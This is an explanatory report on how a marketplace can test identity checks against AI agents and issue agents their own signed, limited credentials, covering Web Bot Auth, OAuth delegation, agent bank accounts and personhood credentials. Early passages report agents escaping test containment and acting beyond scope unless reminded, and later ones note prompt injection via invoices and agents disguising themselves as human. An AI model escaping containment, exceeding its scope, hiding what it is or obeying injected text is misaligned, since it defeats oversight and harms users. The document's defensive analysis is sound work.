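For the document check, it would help to test separately whether an agent can work through the supplier's screens and whether fake documents get through, which RepliBench tested together. Staff volunteers could lend their own documents for the first test. For the second, the supplier could use specimens from a specialist laboratory, as the Department of Homeland Security did. No model would have to forge anything, and the marketplace would know which half of the check had failed.

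The test also needs honest human applicants, including some with old phones and some who use screen readers. Without them, a check that rejected everyone would look perfect because it stopped every agent.

The 2026 incidents show how such a test can go wrong. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that they had different causes: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. In his view, nobody was monitoring any of them. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and will require a reason for each decision to allow internet access.

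Written instructions are not enough to contain an agent. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The marketplace should therefore run the test on an isolated copy of its site, with network controls that let the agent reach nothing else. Afterwards it should close every account the agents opened and cancel the passwords and keys for those accounts, so that the next agent can't use them.

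## Giving agents accounts that say what they are

Some agents that try to use the marketplace will belong to its customers. Ana Ruiz might want one to answer buyers while she repairs bicycles, and a buyer might send one to compare prices. If the site treats all automation as an attack, it loses this business, and customers who still want to use an agent have a reason to disguise it.

### Why blocking every agent rewards those that hide

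Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to figures from the bot-detection company HUMAN Security in Fortune (2026). That is roughly an 80-fold increase, though probably from a very small base. Many websites respond by blocking them. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a new Cloudflare default, due to start on 15 September 2026, that blocks AI-training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising. It applies to newly added websites unless the owner opts out. Cloudflare handles more than a fifth of the web, so its default affects a large share of new sites.

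A site can only block the agents it recognises. Cloudflare's bot detection caught just one of the seven agents in the *FP-Agent* tests. A site that refuses all declared agents would therefore still usually let in those that hide what they are. Wang and colleagues point out that some browsing agents don't identify themselves, which defeats any voluntary scheme.

Many developers have not made their agents disclose by default that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents in use and found no documented practice of such disclosure for 21 of them. Six used browser labels and network addresses that made their traffic look human.

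In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email from a sender who claimed to be an autonomous agent. The sender said that it disclosed it was an AI in everything it posted, but that sites refused it exactly as they would refuse a bot that didn't. It said that during 20 hours of trying, CAPTCHAs, network reputation and limits on new accounts had stopped it before it ever reached an identity check. Nobody has confirmed that software wrote the email, and Schneier accepts that a person might have. The complaint about incentives is sound either way, because agents have little reason to disclose what they are if sites refuse them regardless.

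### Three policies for a customer's agent

| Policy | What the site learns when the agent acts | What it can do if the agent misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all agents | Nothing about the ones it fails to detect | Close the account, which may belong to a good customer |
| Let the agent use its owner's login | That someone or something logged in as Ruiz | Lock the account, which shuts Ruiz out too |
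| Give the agent its own credential | That this agent acted with Ruiz's permission | Cancel the agent's credential and leave hers alone |

Refusing agents makes sense where people use the service to meet other people, as on a dating site. For a marketplace, it is usually better to give the agent a separate credential, provided it has limited powers, an expiry date and a named person or company responsible for its use. Ruiz might let her agent answer messages and post listings for 30 days, but not change her payout account. Someone who stole the credential on day 20 could post bad listings for ten days but could not redirect her money. Someone who stole her password could try to do both until she changed it.

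Companies often fail to give even their own agents accounts that identify them as agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

### How a signed request works

A site has to recognise agents before it can apply separate rules to them. Browsers and bots send a label that names their software, but the label alone is poor evidence because anyone can copy it. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT to about 700,000 websites, and almost 80% let them through. Some of those sites may admit everyone, so the figure doesn't show how many were fooled.

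Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. It is a draft standard that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes technical standards for the internet, adopted in September 2026. A signed request involves five steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website, as Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* shows OpenAI doing.
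2. The agent prepares a request and lists the details that the signature will cover. These include the site it is contacting, the address of its operator's keys and an expiry time.
3. The agent signs those details with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and uses it to check the signature.
5. The site decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

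An operator doesn't have to register or share a password with each site. It can join a public list such as Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, but the protocol doesn't require this.

The check can also be inconclusive, for instance if the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as "unverified" and keep it separate from those with invalid signatures. A site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, since people's browsers don't sign requests either.

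When the Agent Index surveyed 30 agents, only ChatGPT's signed its requests. According to CHEQ, another company that sells bot detection, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it was signing requests, and Google began doing so in June. Shopify's signed agents qualify for higher rate limits and can take certain extra actions, and benefits like these give operators a reason to sign.

### What a valid signature leaves open

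A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular address signed those details. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a website, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If the marketplace blocks his address, he can set up another. The signature is most useful for building a reputation, since an operator with two years of good conduct at one address would risk losing that reputation by misbehaving.

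The signature may also cover less than a site expects. It has to cover the site's name, but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who captured such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends expiry within 24 hours. The marketplace could require signatures on orders to cover the page and a digest of the form (a short code calculated from its contents), so that nobody could change a signed order for a $50 lamp into one for a $500 bicycle.

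If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website. Sites that have saved a copy of the public key will still accept the stolen key until they next refresh that copy, because the draft has no faster way to cancel a key.

The signature usually identifies the company that runs the agent, not the customer who sent it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* makes this distinction, describing agents as bots that work for end users. If a company signs for all its customers with one key, a site that blocks the key because of one abuser also blocks all the others. Giving each person a key would solve this, but Meunier and Major advise against it because sites could then track individuals.

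A signature also doesn't show that a language model is acting, since a simple script with the key could produce it too. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes testing for this separately. The site generates a passage from a private template and asks a question that requires understanding it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. In a second test, classifiers distinguished people, scripts and agents by their behaviour on shopping sites. Their average accuracy was 95.8%, but the study had only 12 human participants and three kinds of agent.

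The question test makes junk requests only slightly more expensive. If a model costs $1 per million tokens, a thousand answers cost about $1.65, which is within the range that commercial services charge for solving CAPTCHAs. A script could also call a language model just to answer the question, then continue without it. The marketplace probably has little need for this test, because who is responsible for an order matters more than whether a model or a script placed it.

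### Linking the agent to its owner

A delegation credential records that a person or company has allowed an agent to do certain things. The usual way to issue one is through OAuth, a standard that many websites use to connect apps. Ruiz logs in to the marketplace herself, sees the permissions the agent has requested and approves them. The marketplace then gives the agent a token, which the agent sends with each later request. Because the marketplace has already checked her licence, it knows whose agent it is.

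The site has a harder problem when it has never identified the owner. Chowdhury proposes a token issued by a company that already manages the owner's identity. The token specifies which operator's agents may use it, on which site, for what purpose and until when, so a thief could not use it with another operator's agent. Each site sees a different pseudonym for the owner, which lets it recognise a returning subscriber without learning her name. In a trial implementation, the whole exchange added less than a millisecond to each request. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar token that lets an agent use its owner's subscriptions.

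A pseudonym is enough for reading a newspaper, but a buyer whose money has disappeared needs more than the seller's pseudonym. The marketplace could accept pseudonymous tokens from agents that only browse, and require a link to a proofed account before an agent sells anything. Both designs are still proposals, and both websites and identity companies would have to adopt them.

Delegation gets more complicated when agents use other agents. Suppose Ruiz's agent delegates pricing to a second agent, which delegates translating the listings to a third. Each should have no more power than the one that delegated to it. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth works well for a single delegation, but that no deployed standard lets a site verify a whole chain. Until one exists, the marketplace could accept only agents that Ruiz has approved directly, and hold her responsible for any other agents they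 use.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credential that also describes the agent. It combines a cryptographic identifier and time-limited authority from a responsible human with a fingerprint of the model and a record of its usual behaviour. The behavioural record is meant to reveal when someone has secretly replaced the model, but it might produce many false alarms, because an ordinary software update could also change an agent's behaviour. The link to a responsible human would be more useful to the marketplace, and it doesn't depend on recognising the model.

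### NIST's work on agents

The February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues is NIST's most direct work on this subject. They ask how organisations should identify agents, authenticate them, limit their powers, record what they do and protect them from prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that an agent reads). Otsuka and colleagues observe that the draft contains no guidance on implementation. This is unsurprising because the draft only proposes a project, but it gives operators no requirements to follow.

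NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Neither effort has yet produced an official equivalent of IAL1 or IAL2 for software, so a service has to state the assurance level of the person behind the agent and describe the agent's credential separately.

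### "Know your agent" and the card networks

Several companies sell "know your agent" checks. Akamai, a web infrastructure company that promotes these checks, says they build on those that businesses already make on customers and companies. Typically, the provider verifies whoever is behind an agent and then gives the agent a credential that other services can check.

Such a credential is only as reliable as the provider's check of the owner. If the provider asked only for an email address, a "verified agent" is no easier to trace than an email account. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products use incompatible formats and trust different issuers, so the label doesn't mean the same thing across products. Before relying on a credential, the marketplace should find out what evidence the owner supplied, how quickly the provider can cancel the credential, and under what circumstances it will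 disclose the owner's name.

Card networks have schemes for agents that shop. Akamai groups Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay with Web Bot Auth because all three aim to make automated visitors verifiable. Visa's protocol uses signed requests to help merchants recognise approved agents. Mastercard's scheme gives the agent a payment token in place of the card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a customer-signed statement of what the agent may buy.

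A signed statement could help settle disputes. If Ruiz authorised a bicycle for up to $300 and the agent paid $450, the record would show that the agent had exceeded her instructions. The schemes still rely on the card issuer to know its customer, and the merchant doesn't normally learn any more about who that customer is.

### A bank account that an agent runs

In April 2026, Meow, a US financial technology company, launched a service that lets an agent apply for and operate a business bank account. Two partner banks provide the banking services. Meow's chief executive describes the process in *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026). Suppose Ruiz asks her agent to open an account for her bicycle company.

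1. The agent signs up with a business email address and reads the code that Meow sends there.
2. It fills in the company's details and lists the beneficial owners.
3. It sends Ruiz a link to Plaid, an outside company that checks identities. She enters her social security number, photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie, which takes about five minutes.
4. Once she has passed, Meow gives the agent a key with limited powers.

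Only the third step, the identity check, connects the application to a real person. According to Meow, an agent can start this check, but a human must finish it. The Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* obscured this requirement by reporting that an agent could complete the KYC checks from a single prompt.

Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a trial in which a person had to sign off on the verification documents. It also reports that the legal holder of the account is a human or a company. The agent is therefore a delegate with unusually broad duties.

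By default, the agent can view the account and prepare payments, but a human must approve each one. In *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*, Arvanaghi (2026) also describes a read-only setting and a "full autonomy" setting, which the customer has to choose. An agent with full autonomy can pay without approval, within limits such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients. Each agent has its own key, and the customer can cancel a key immediately without affecting the others.

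Meow enforces these limits through the key, so hostile instructions in an invoice can't make an agent on the default setting send money. They could still make it prepare a false payment. If Ruiz approves 50 payments every morning without reading them, the approval step gives her little protection. If she gives the agent full autonomy, she might not look at the account for months.

The published evidence comes mainly from Meow, launch coverage and Archetype, an investor in Meow. It shows how the service is designed, but not how often its checks fail or how many customers choose full autonomy.

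Other companies also keep a business in charge of the account. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* reports that Stripe's customers decide which accounts an agent can use and when a payment needs human approval. Ant International describes its product as an account that an agent can hold. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, Ant checks the agent's identity, lets the business step in, and covers all losses if the agent is tricked by a malicious prompt or misreads an instruction. Covering those losses doesn't make the agent a legal account holder.

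### Showing that there is one human, without a name

The methods so far help a service find out who is responsible for an agent. Proof of personhood is designed to show that two accounts don't belong to the same person. That is enough for a service that gives out one voucher per person, which doesn't need to know anyone's name.

In their 2024 paper *Personhood Credentials*, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues say that the issuer must limit how many credentials each person can get, ideally to one, and that services must not be able to link a person's activity on different sites, even with the issuer's help.

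To enrol, the person shows the issuer that she doesn't already have a credential, for example with a biometric scan or a government record. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public entry to a list. When she joins the marketplace, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that her secret matches an entry on the list without revealing which one. The phone also calculates an identifier from the secret and the marketplace's name. She gets the same identifier every time she signs up there, so the marketplace can refuse a second account. Another site sees a different identifier, so the two sites can't use the identifiers to compare records.

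World ID is the best-known system of this kind. A device called an Orb photographs a person's eyes, turns the pattern of each iris into a code, and compares the codes with those of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the person gets a World ID, which she keeps on her phone.

World's AgentKit, which can be used alongside x402 payments, lets a person use her World ID to register an agent's cryptocurrency wallet. When the agent visits a site, it signs a message with the wallet's key, and the site looks up the wallet in a public registry to find an anonymous identifier for the person who registered it. If one person registers ten agents, all ten lead to the same identifier, so the site can limit them to one free trial in total. If every site sees the same identifier, the shared registry weakens privacy, because sites could link one person's agents.

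### Objections to personhood credentials

The most common objection is to the use of biometrics, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Spain's data protection authority stopped World's scanning in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data World had collected there. World responds that the Orb doesn't keep the images, and that the iris codes are split into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations. Splitting the codes would limit the damage from a breach at one organisation, but people being scanned still have to trust a device they can't inspect. An issuer could avoid new scans by using passport chips, but that would exclude people without passports and might give two credentials to someone with two nationalities.

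People may also enrol under pressure. World has offered cryptocurrency to people who enrol, and a 2022 investigation by MIT Technology Review reported deceptive recruitment in poorer countries. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying people for scans because money could undermine free consent. Even without payments, people would face pressure to enrol if they needed a credential for work or banking, so services need to offer an alternative.

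People can also sell or lend their credentials, and the cryptography can't detect this because the proof is valid whoever holds the phone. Someone who rents a credential for $10 to claim the marketplace's $2 voucher loses $8. But if 20 services offer similar vouchers, he collects $40 and makes a profit of $30. The privacy protection makes this harder to catch, because the services can't see that the same credential is behind all 20 claims.

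As with borrowed accounts, expiry dates and repeated face checks make lending less convenient but don't stop a lender who is willing to help each time. But someone who wants a thousand accounts has to find a thousand people who haven't already used their credentials on that site, which is probably much harder than buying a thousand phone codes.

The last major objection is that one issuer would have too much power. It could refuse to enrol someone, cancel a credential or secretly issue credentials to thousands of people who don't exist. Outsiders would struggle to detect the false credentials because the system hides who is using it. Independent audits of enrolment would help. Adler and colleagues also favour having several issuers, which gives people a choice but loosens the limit on accounts per person. If the marketplace accepts five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts.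 That would hardly matter for vouchers, but five reviews from one buyer could mislead people about a seller with only ten reviews.

### What the credential can't tell the marketplace

Like a document check, a personhood credential doesn't show who is using the account now. Ruiz could still leave every decision to her agent, or lend the credential to a neighbour whose agent uses it. AgentKit at least lets owners declare their agents, but it shows the site only that some enrolled person registered the agent.

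If a seller with such a credential takes a buyer's money and disappears, the marketplace can ban his identifier, and he would need another person's credential to come back. But the credential doesn't give the buyer or the police his name. The marketplace could therefore use proof of personhood to limit vouchers and reviews, and still require IAL2 before it pays a seller, whether Ruiz or her agent runs the account.
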